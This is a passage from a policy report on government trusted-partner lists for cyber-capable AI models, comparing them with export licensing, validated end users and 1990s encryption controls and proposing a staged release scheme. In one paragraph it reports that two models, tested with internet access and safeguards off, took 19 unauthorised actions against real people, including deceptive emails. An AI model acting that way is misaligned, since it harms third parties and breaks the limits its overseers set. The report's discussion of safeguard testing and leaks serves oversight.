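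Leaks are also not independent, because many customers use the same cloud platforms, password systems and security contractors. In the extreme case where all 100 customers depend on one contractor with a 1% chance of leaking, and the model can't get out any other way, the chance of any leak is only 1%, but a single failure exposes all 100 accounts. The formula also leaves out people who are not customers, like the evaluator in the Mythos Preview case.

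Finally, the formula gives every leak the same weight, although the harm would differ enormously between a curious forum member with a borrowed login, a criminal with one exploit and a rival developer with 13 million answers.

### What a small list can still achieve

A list of approved customers can still limit access even if some of them pass the capability on to others. Many chips have been smuggled despite export controls, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that they amount to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese developers have had to pay dealers for them, wait for deliveries and do without the manufacturer's support. Epoch puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price.

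Some evidence also suggests that reviewing buyers before a sale reduces diversion. GAO found that 56% of the Commerce Department's end-use checks worldwide from 2008 to 2010 concerned goods exported without a licence. In 13 countries known for transshipment, such goods accounted for about 94% of the unfavourable results. Some of these goods reached Iran through Hong Kong and ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq. The comparison between the two percentages is rough, since they cover different sets of countries and officials choose suspicious shipments to check. But it suggests that smugglers prefer goods sold without a review of the buyer.

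A short list of approved customers also limits the volume of copying from a hosted model. Suppose one customer sends 10,000 requests a day and secretly uses them all for distillation. Collecting as many answers as MiniMax did would take 1,300 days, which would give a provider that reviews each account plenty of time to ask questions. Collecting as many as DeepSeek did would take only 15 days. A short list therefore protects much better against wholesale copying than against the theft of one narrow skill, and it does almost nothing to stop the theft of a single exploit.

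When few customers have access, each leak also has few possible sources. Anthropic had to work out who was behind 24,000 accounts from indirect clues, but a provider with 20 named customers, each with separate logins, can often find the responsible organisation in its logs and warn the others. An employee who knows this has more reason to fear being caught than an anonymous user of a proxy service.

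The strongest argument for a small list is that it may not have to hold for long. If each of 100 customers has a 1% chance of leaking over a whole year, and a leak is equally likely on any day, the chance of at least one is:

- about 4% in 13 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview
- about 22% in 13 weeks, roughly the head start Glasswing's first members had
- about 63% in a year.

Delaying access by even a few weeks can matter. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Under a named list, MiniMax could not have used that model until general release, unless it had gained access through an approved customer.

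Assuming that every day is equally risky probably understates the risk of short previews. Interest in a restricted model is highest when it is new, and the forum group reached Mythos Preview on its first day. Diversion can also be quick once a route exists, as with the $510 million worth of servers that left in three weeks. A provider should therefore watch approved accounts most closely in the first days of a release, when a leak would deprive defenders of most of their head start.

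## Selection criteria, secrecy and unequal access

Officials can reduce the risk of a leak by choosing careful customers, but they have not published how they chose the trusted partners of 2026. A firm left off the list cannot find out why and has no known way to apply, so it has fewer options than an exporter whose application BIS refuses.

### What a refused exporter can do

The Export Administration Regulations set out how BIS judges an application. Depending on the item and destination, BIS starts from a presumption of approval or denial, or decides case by case. The regulations also list factors such as the risk of diversion to a military user. The firm selling a radar to the airport in Malaysia can read all this before it applies.

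If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the firm in writing and explain why, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The firm has 20 days to reply before the refusal becomes final, and can then appeal within 45 days to the head of BIS. The current head, Kessler, has insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, so a firm may be appealing to the official who blocked its application.

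Courts offer little further help, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A judge will generally hear only a claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

Export licensing is also partly secret. BIS publishes its rules and yearly totals, but the Act generally keeps the names of applicants and licence holders confidential.

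### What officials have disclosed about trusted partners

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in court in September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy says it had asked four federal bodies for the text of the White House framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. None had released any records.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused on 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported that the administration had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

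The index of records that came with the refusal gives some idea of how the selection works. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that it could withhold the messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Cyber Director's office.

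This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve some or all of them, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. If so, a firm's best way onto the list is to be a customer that a developer wants to propose. A hospital network that has never bought anything from OpenAI would have no obvious way to get on it.

The index does not describe any standard for choosing customers, though the seven-page framework itself may contain one. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. They also said that various officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. A refused customer would therefore not know where to complain.

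The government's reason for keeping the framework secret has also shifted. Protect Democracy quotes a White House official who said in August that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework under an exemption that protects classified information. It may have classified the framework after August, or the official may have been wrong about its status.

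### Small firms and open-source developers

Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown and dropped its case after regaining access, was not on the Mythos 5 list. Its chief executive told the court in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) that he did not know what separated the listed organisations from his own and could not find out whether his competitors were among them.

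Rothrock was in the middle of four large projects when Fable 5 went offline. He wrote that switching models sets development back by weeks, and that he might have to move engineers from product work to building backups in case of another shutdown. He says a company can plan only around rules it can see, though he does not oppose careful review of powerful models.

Chavez (2026), an investor in start-ups, makes a similar argument in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*. He built data companies under strict European and American privacy laws, but he could read those laws and design products to comply with them. He argues that a secret regime favours established companies because new ones have no government-relations staff and no access to private meetings.

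Both men gave their statements in support of a lawsuit seeking publication, and neither described losing a particular sale to a trusted partner. Their evidence shows that secrecy makes planning harder, but not how much business the list has moved from small firms to large ones.

The largest AI developers saw the White House's AI framework before other developers did. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then previewed the finished text with a selected group and generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

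The effect on open-source developers is less clear, because the framework exempts open models. Some people expect the exemption to help developers who are trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Open models also had at least one powerful supporter at the August meetings. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

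Connections can matter even when the rules are public. In the CSIS survey, several exporters said they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Forty per cent of respondents had hired consultants or lawyers to help get licences, and only 8% called BIS "very responsive". Nearly all of these companies had full-time export compliance staff. A small hospital or a five-person security firm would find it much harder to pay for that kind of access.

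### Allied governments and foreign firms

Allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners. Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom about the framework in August; the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

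In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Wanting to go first is understandable, because the companies are American and each additional tester is another place from which a model could leak.

But testing by allies can benefit Americans too. Nolan reports that in July the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the result does not represent ordinary use. Developers would still want to know about such behaviour before release, and a long wait for American approval could delay its discovery.

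Foreign companies and workers face similar uncertainty. All of Legion's software developers except Rothrock are in Canada, and he wrote that he was making staffing decisions without knowing whether the new framework restricts access by nationality.

Some foreign customers will turn to non-American models. Exporters told CSIS that their customers were seeking suppliers outside the American licensing system and increasingly saw American firms as unreliable. A foreign bank that cannot tell whether it will ever qualify for an American model has the same reason to build on a Chinese one, especially now that the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

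### Licences as bargaining objects

Officials who can grant or withhold something valuable can ask for something in return. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. A similar requirement applied to AMD's MI308. In August, both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

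The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Critics argued that the deal broke both rules. But the companies had little reason to challenge an arrangement that reopened a huge market.

The companies had to make a payment that was not among the published licensing factors and did not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. This is true even if, as a supporter could say, officials already considered the H20's risk acceptable and simply got the public a share of the profits.

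There is no public evidence that anyone has paid or done a favour for a place on a trusted-partner list, but critics worry because the conditions for such deals exist. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the June executive order a step in the right direction but warned that the government's discretion over models and partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

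The events of June fit this suspicion, but they also fit an innocent explanation. Anthropic got a compulsory order, while OpenAI got a request. Rothrock notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still offered the capability that reportedly worried officials. But officials may have judged Anthropic's new models more dangerous overall, or its safeguards worse. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same one to both companies.

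### The case for secrecy and discretion

The government has some good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If the list of partners were public, attackers would know which organisations have logins to the most dangerous models. A developer who knew the exact technical threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Officials may also refuse a company because of intelligence about its owners, and a full explanation could expose the source.

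Speed is another argument for discretion. Writing a regulation and collecting public comments can take many months, and the model may be obsolete by then. In June, officials restored the first organisations' access to Mythos 5 in two weeks by negotiating a list.

These arguments are much weaker for the customer criteria. Anthropic has described what it looks for in Glasswing members, and OpenAI has described who qualifies for each of its levels. An attacker who learns that a hospital must prove it controls its servers still has to convincingly pose as one. Speed may justify skipping a public consultation but not withholding a finished document, since the government could have published the seven pages on the day it completed them.

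When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. This objection would apply even if every rule and name were public. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it, since it loses sales while a model is restricted.

### What open rules would change

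Some complaints about the 2026 lists are therefore about secrecy, and others are about approving customers one at a time.

| Complaint | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A firm cannot tell how to qualify | Published criteria and an application form | Officials could still interpret vague criteria as they liked |
| Connected firms learn more | Automatic status updates and deadlines | Large firms could still afford better applications |
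| Officials may favour friends or punish critics | Written reasons and an independent audit | Deals that suit both the official and the company |
| Most defenders are left out | A longer list | More work for reviewers and more chances of a leak |
| Allies and foreign staff are excluded | A published policy on nationality | The exclusion itself, if it is deliberate |

Published criteria work best when everyone who meets them is admitted. They help much less when places are scarce. If the 7,200 people and teams credited with finding a software flaw in 2024 all applied for 20 places, at least 7,180 would be turned away, however clear the criteria were.

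The usefulness of deadlines and appeals also depends on how long the restriction lasts. An exporter has 20 days to answer a notice of intended refusal, which is longer than the entire 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. An appeal against exclusion from that preview would be pointless, but an appeal over standing trusted-partner status could be very useful, because a firm that won would get early access to later models.

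A faster procedure would suit AI models better than the export procedure. Officials could justify each refusal from a short published list of reasons, such as weak security or unclear ownership. The applicant could fix the problem or reply once, and a different official could answer within ten working days. At BIS's 2023 refusal rate, 100,000 applications a year would produce about 1,500 refusals, few enough for a second person to review each one.

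When the reason is secret intelligence, the second official could at least read the evidence. The applicant still could not correct a mistake in it, for instance if officials had confused the company with another of the same name. If officials told the applicant the general subject, such as "ownership", it could send documents that might clear up the error.

Moving the decision to another agency would not be enough alone. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question the agency's work. Her proposal would probably be more open than the present arrangement. But BIS is already a civilian agency with published rules and an appeals process, and these did not prevent the Nvidia deal.

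An outside check on the lists would do more to limit favouritism. Inspectors general already audit BIS's enforcement work. An inspector general who could also read which names developers proposed, which ones officials removed and the reasons they recorded could look for political patterns and report them to Congress without naming any partner. This would require officials to record a reason for each decision, and there is no public evidence that they do.

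## Moving from individual licences to approved classes

Officials have to decide on every name on a list, even if an auditor can check how they chose. Export agencies have reduced this work by approving whole classes of goods, destinations or buyers. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that most exports subject to the Bureau of Industry and Security's controls went out without a licence.

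### Licence exceptions

A licence exception lets an exporter ship items that would otherwise need a licence, as long as the shipment meets conditions in the regulations. The exporter reads the rule and decides whether the item, the destination and the buyer fit, without applying for the exception.

One example is Strategic Trade Authorization, which BIS finalised in June 2011. It covers a wide range of items going to 36 countries, many of them NATO allies, according to GAO. For eight other destinations, including Hong Kong, India and Singapore, it covers only less sensitive items. In January 2026, BIS made some civil drones eligible, including certain crop sprayers, Miller & Chevalier reports.

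The exporter must still give the buyer the item's control list number and state that the shipment relies on the exception. This makes it harder for a buyer who passes the item on to claim they didn't know it was controlled. The exporter must also file shipping data with the government and keep records.

The weakness is that no official reviews the buyer before the goods leave. BIS has to find problems in shipping data, which a 2006 GAO audit found it had not comprehensively analysed. In 2012 some officials warned GAO that fewer licences would mean less information before export and more need for checks afterwards. The Commerce Department was about to take over as many as 30,000 licence applications from the State Department, yet it planned to keep making 850 end-use checks a year.

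GAO found that unlicensed goods accounted for most of the bad results in transshipment countries. This is only weak evidence against licence exceptions, because GAO's figures combine goods shipped under an exception with goods that never needed a licence.

### General licences in Europe

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation contains eight general authorisations, which work much like American licence exceptions. The broadest lets any EU exporter send most dual-use items to a few close partners, such as the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. The exporter notifies its national authority that it is using the authorisation and keeps records for at least five years. The authority can bar an exporter from using the authorisation if it reasonably suspects that the exporter cannot comply.

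Another authorisation covers software and technology that a company sends to its own subsidiaries and sister companies in certain countries. The company needs an internal compliance programme, meaning written procedures and staff to carry them out. A rule like this would suit the hypothetical software firm whose security team is spread over ten countries.

The United Kingdom also uses open general licences for some arms. Exporters register online, and officials later audit their records. One of these licences, which covers parts for the F-35 fighter, proved hard to withdraw for a single country. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel but largely exempted F-35 parts. Manufacturers send many of these parts to a pool that serves every country flying the jet, and ministers said they could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole programme. In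 June 2025 the High Court declined to overturn that decision.

The shared pool caused much of this difficulty, which might also have arisen with individual licences for the same parts. A model provider has an easier task because it can close one customer's account without affecting the others.

### Validated end users

A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has approved to receive listed items at named sites. Its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. BIS created the status in June 2007 for "trusted" companies in China and later extended it to India.

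Under the vetting GAO described in 2008, an applicant listed the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them, and agreed to visits by American officials. The Commerce Department checked the applicant's ownership, licensing history and business, and any intelligence about it. A committee of several departments then had to approve the applicant unanimously, but could remove it by majority vote.

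Approved companies had to certify that they would use the items only for civilian purposes and keep records that officials could review. The Commerce Department also planned to review each company every six months and to visit if a review gave it reason to.

The programme had the potential to greatly reduce individual licensing. The first five companies had received 18% of the value of all licensed trade with China in 2006, and the department expected five more to bring the share to 40%. But by June 2008, only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials had received any of these goods under the programme. About 94% of chipmaking equipment exports to China still went under ordinary licences.

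Paperwork was part of the reason. China would not let companies host American inspectors without its permission, and the two governments had not agreed on how visits would work. As a stopgap, the Commerce Department asked the approved companies for statements from the Chinese government, although the programme's rules did not require them. Some suppliers decided their old licences were less trouble. GAO recommended suspending the programme until the governments had an agreement on visits. The department disagreed, arguing that a classified 2004 agreement already allowed the visits.

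### The data-centre version and the 2025 withdrawals

In October 2024 BIS extended the programme to foreign data centres that wanted advanced AI chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), asked much more of applicants than the original had. A data centre had to submit:

- a list of its current and potential customers
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting
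- an account of how much computing power each use would need.

The review also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe use. An approved data centre had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and how they were using the chips. BIS expected only ten applications, so it could check each one closely, but it would rely on approved data centres to supervise their own customers, much as a government would rely on a model provider.

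The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further and created a "universal" status, which gave companies that own data centres a single authorisation, according to *New BIS License Types C76* (2025). The Trump administration left the rule unenforced.

Meanwhile, BIS was ending some of the original approvals. It removed three parties from the programme in December 2024 (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In August 2025 it announced that it was removing three more entries, for chip plants in China listed under Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. Fortune (2025) reported that BIS then told the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that its Nanjing plant would also lose the status.

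BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that revoking the three approvals would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. At BIS's 2023 pace, those applications would take about six staff to process, so the approvals had been saving roughly that much work.

They had also made each plant dependent on one decision. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls the programme a "loophole" and objects that no American-owned plant had the same privilege, but it does not accuse any of the plants of diverting equipment. A company could lose its status because a new administration disliked the policy, even if it had kept every promise.

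The companies had 120 days to get licences. BIS said it would let them keep existing plants running but would not license expansion or better technology. In late December 2025 the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Lee reports a similar approval for TSMC. An annual licence saves most of the paperwork, but the company has to reapply every year.

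### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until the 1990s, the United States treated nearly all encryption as a weapon. Exporters needed licences from the State Department, which generally allowed commercial products with 40-bit keys but made some exceptions for banks and the subsidiaries of American firms. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government then relaxed the rules in steps:

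- **1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop, within two years, a way for a third party to recover the keys.
- **1997:** Banks could get products of any strength for financial transactions after a single review.
- **1998:** The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and extended the banks' favourable treatment to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants.
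- **January 2000:** A licence exception allowed exports of any strength to non-government users almost everywhere, after a technical review of the product.

Companies could ship 30 days after submitting a product for review, and had to report many of their sales afterwards. In October 2000 the government dropped the 30-day wait for 23 countries, including all the members of the European Union.

Foreign supply of encryption products was one source of pressure. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University collected information on 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, 2016). Their survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), found that development abroad was spreading to more countries.

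In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, free of charge, and copies soon left the United States over the internet. Under the 2000 US export rules, anyone could export publicly available source code by sending the government a link or a copy, according to FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*. Proprietary products still needed a review.

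In May 1999 a federal appeals court added to the pressure by holding that the restrictions on source code violated the right to free speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

The exception reduced licensing quickly. The Commerce Department handled 1,749 encryption applications in fiscal 1999, according to the *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) gives 1,094 applications for fiscal 2000, a fall of 37%, and officials refused only nine of them.

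But the agency also processed 680 requests to review products in the months after the exception began. With the 1,094 applications, that made 1,774 files, slightly more than the year before. The comparison is rough, because officials had also reviewed some products in 1999. Still, reviewing a product once and letting thousands of customers buy it was a much better use of the same effort than reviewing individual sales.

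### What the encryption case proves

Critics of AI controls often cite this history as evidence that restricting software is futile. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, argues that the capability spreads anyway and that the rules mainly bind people who obey the law.

Companies in the 1990s also complained that the export rules hurt them at home. They found it impractical to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners, so they argued that the rules were holding back American technology in general.

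The government disagreed, arguing in the 2001 report that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most foreign producers were in friendly countries. The agency was judging its own programme, so its view is not neutral evidence. But the 1999 survey is not conclusive either, because many of the 805 products may have had few users.

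AI models also differ from encryption software in ways that favour control. Corgea concedes that a hosted model has a "real chokepoint", since customers have to go through the provider. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas an exploit is used against somebody else.

Tools for breaking encryption are a closer comparison. The October 2000 rules relaxed controls on encryption itself but still required a licence for these "cryptanalytic items", even for the 23 favoured countries. The encryption precedent is therefore a strong argument against licensing published weights, which spread as easily as PGP did, but a much weaker one against licensing hosted access to a model that writes exploits.

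### Foreign availability and the lead over rivals

Under export law, a controlled item has "foreign availability" if buyers can get something of comparable quality elsewhere, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. In 2008, GAO reported that the Commerce Department had cut a list of items it controlled for military use in China from 47 to 31, partly because of information about foreign availability.

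The US government has not always treated foreign availability as a reason to lift export controls. President Clinton's 1996 order said that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. It let the Commerce Secretary consider foreign supply but did not require the department to lift any control because of it.

For AI models, the lead is short. The UK's AI Security Institute put the two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones in cyber work. The best open-weight models are also Chinese and trail the frontier by months. The gap can be smaller on general tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched Fable 5 a little over five weeks after Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic had blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks, so that result is weak evidence about hacking ability. A government that restricts a model because of its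 cyber skills should measure the lag in those skills.

Restrictions on a new model can be useful for about 17 weeks if the lag is four months, or about 30 weeks if it is seven. The encryption rules for banks and other sectors lasted nearly three years before general release replaced them, so a similar arrangement for a model would have to achieve its purpose in much less time.

### A three-stage scheme

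When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", as Mayer Brown quotes it. One possible process would start by requiring individual approval for each customer, then relax that requirement as the reasons for it weaken. The sizes and dates below are illustrative and assume a four-month lag.

| Stage | Who gets access | Duties | Latest end |
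|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | 20 to 100 makers of widely used software, and the contractors who test the model | Named users, full logs, no resale, prompt reports of flaws to maintainers | Week 10 |
| Class approval | Several thousand organisations in listed sectors that meet a published security standard | Registration, an outside security audit, named users, logs, monthly reports, consent to inspection | Week 17 |
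| General release | Anyone | Ordinary sign-up; the provider filters requests and monitors accounts | None |

A defender needs about ten weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch, going by the averages Landolt and colleagues calculated. The most widely used software should come first, because one repair protects everyone who installs it.

Class approval would then admit hospitals, banks, power companies and smaller software firms. Seven weeks is too short for most of them to find and repair flaws in their own programs, though they could find the weakest points and install the patches from the first stage. If the lag turned out to be seven months, this stage could run for 20 weeks, long enough for the organisations to finish their own repairs.

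Members of an approved class would have to qualify before the model came out, because BIS's average review in 2025 took 62 days, longer than the whole second stage. A hospital network could instead have its security audited once a year and register for models up to a stated capability level, much like a validated end user. If the class had 5,000 members, officials could inspect 5% of them a year by visiting one each working day. Independent researchers have no company security team to audit, but they could qualify through a record of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly.

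Officials can draw some rules for this stage from the validated end-user programme. They should settle how inspections will work before they approve anyone. Class approval should require less paperwork than an individual licence, or customers will not use it. Members should report monthly, because the half-yearly reports that BIS asked data centres for would arrive after the stage had ended. A member that has followed the rules should get notice and reasons before a change of policy ends its access.

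If an approved class has thousands of members, at least one leak is almost certain under the assumptions used earlier for smaller lists. Officials should therefore open the second stage only when they could tolerate a few attackers getting access to the model.

### Tests for moving to the next stage

The individual stage could end early if the approved companies had shipped patches for, say, 90% of the serious flaws they had reported finding with the model. A company could raise this percentage by not reporting flaws that are hard to fix, and a very capable model might find flaws faster than anyone could patch them. The fixed end date prevents a backlog of unpatched flaws from keeping everyone else out indefinitely.

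Measuring repairs would also show whether early access was achieving its purpose, since a scheme that counted only leaks could look successful even if nobody fixed anything. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that concentrating on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable systems.

Before general release, outside testers should try to get past the safeguards of the public version. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, because a method that worked 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of failing 300 times in a row. But an attacker who can try a 1% method 100 times has a 63% chance of success. The provider must therefore also show that it closes accounts after a few suspicious attempts. Real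 attackers will invent methods that the testers did not try, so passing this test would lower the risk without removing it.

The availability test is whether anyone can already get an equally capable model without approval. Officials would run the same cyber tests on the restricted model and on the best models available to the public, including open-weight ones. Quantity, the other half of the export test, matters less here because anyone can copy published weights, though running a large model still takes expensive hardware. A foreign hosted model also counts if its provider accepts customers without checking them.

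If an equally capable model is available, the restriction should normally end even if the repairs are unfinished, because attackers can use the other model while many defenders still lack access to the restricted one. The main objection is that this lets the least careful developer set the release date for everyone. That concern justifies keeping the safeguards on the public version and requiring the two models to match closely on several tests, but not denying a hospital a tool that criminals already have.

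Officials should run this test on a schedule, perhaps every four weeks, without waiting for a request. GAO found that the Commerce Department had never formally assessed the foreign availability of chipmaking equipment, and the department's main explanation was that no manufacturer had asked it to. The developer could also request a test at any time.

If the safeguards fail their test and no equal model is available by week 17, officials should have to publish a reason for each extension. Otherwise a temporary stage could easily become permanent.

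### Limiting the capability instead of the customer

A government can also restrict what a product can do and let anyone buy it. The 40-bit limit on encryption worked this way. Most foreign buyers needed no individual approval, but even the honest ones got weak encryption.

AI providers can limit a model more selectively, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and OpenAI with its access levels.

Licensing only the dangerous capability can greatly reduce the number of applications. Suppose a model has a million business customers and 1% of them need it to write exploits. If the government licenses the whole model, officials have a million applications to review, but if the provider blocks exploit writing by default, only the 10,000 customers who need it have to apply. The others can translate emails or write code without waiting, whereas businesses had to wait for even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

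Limiting the capability is better when few customers need the dangerous function, the provider can block it without damaging much else, and the block is hard to get around. Licensing people is better when attackers and defenders send the same requests, because a filter cannot separate the two groups.

The two methods work best together. Everyone could use the model with the block in place, and only customers who want the block removed would go through the stages. After the rest of the model goes on general sale, some functions, such as breaking into live systems, could stay under class approval, as code-breaking tools did in 2000.

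Neither method works once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer has to run the safety tests and allow time for repairs before then.
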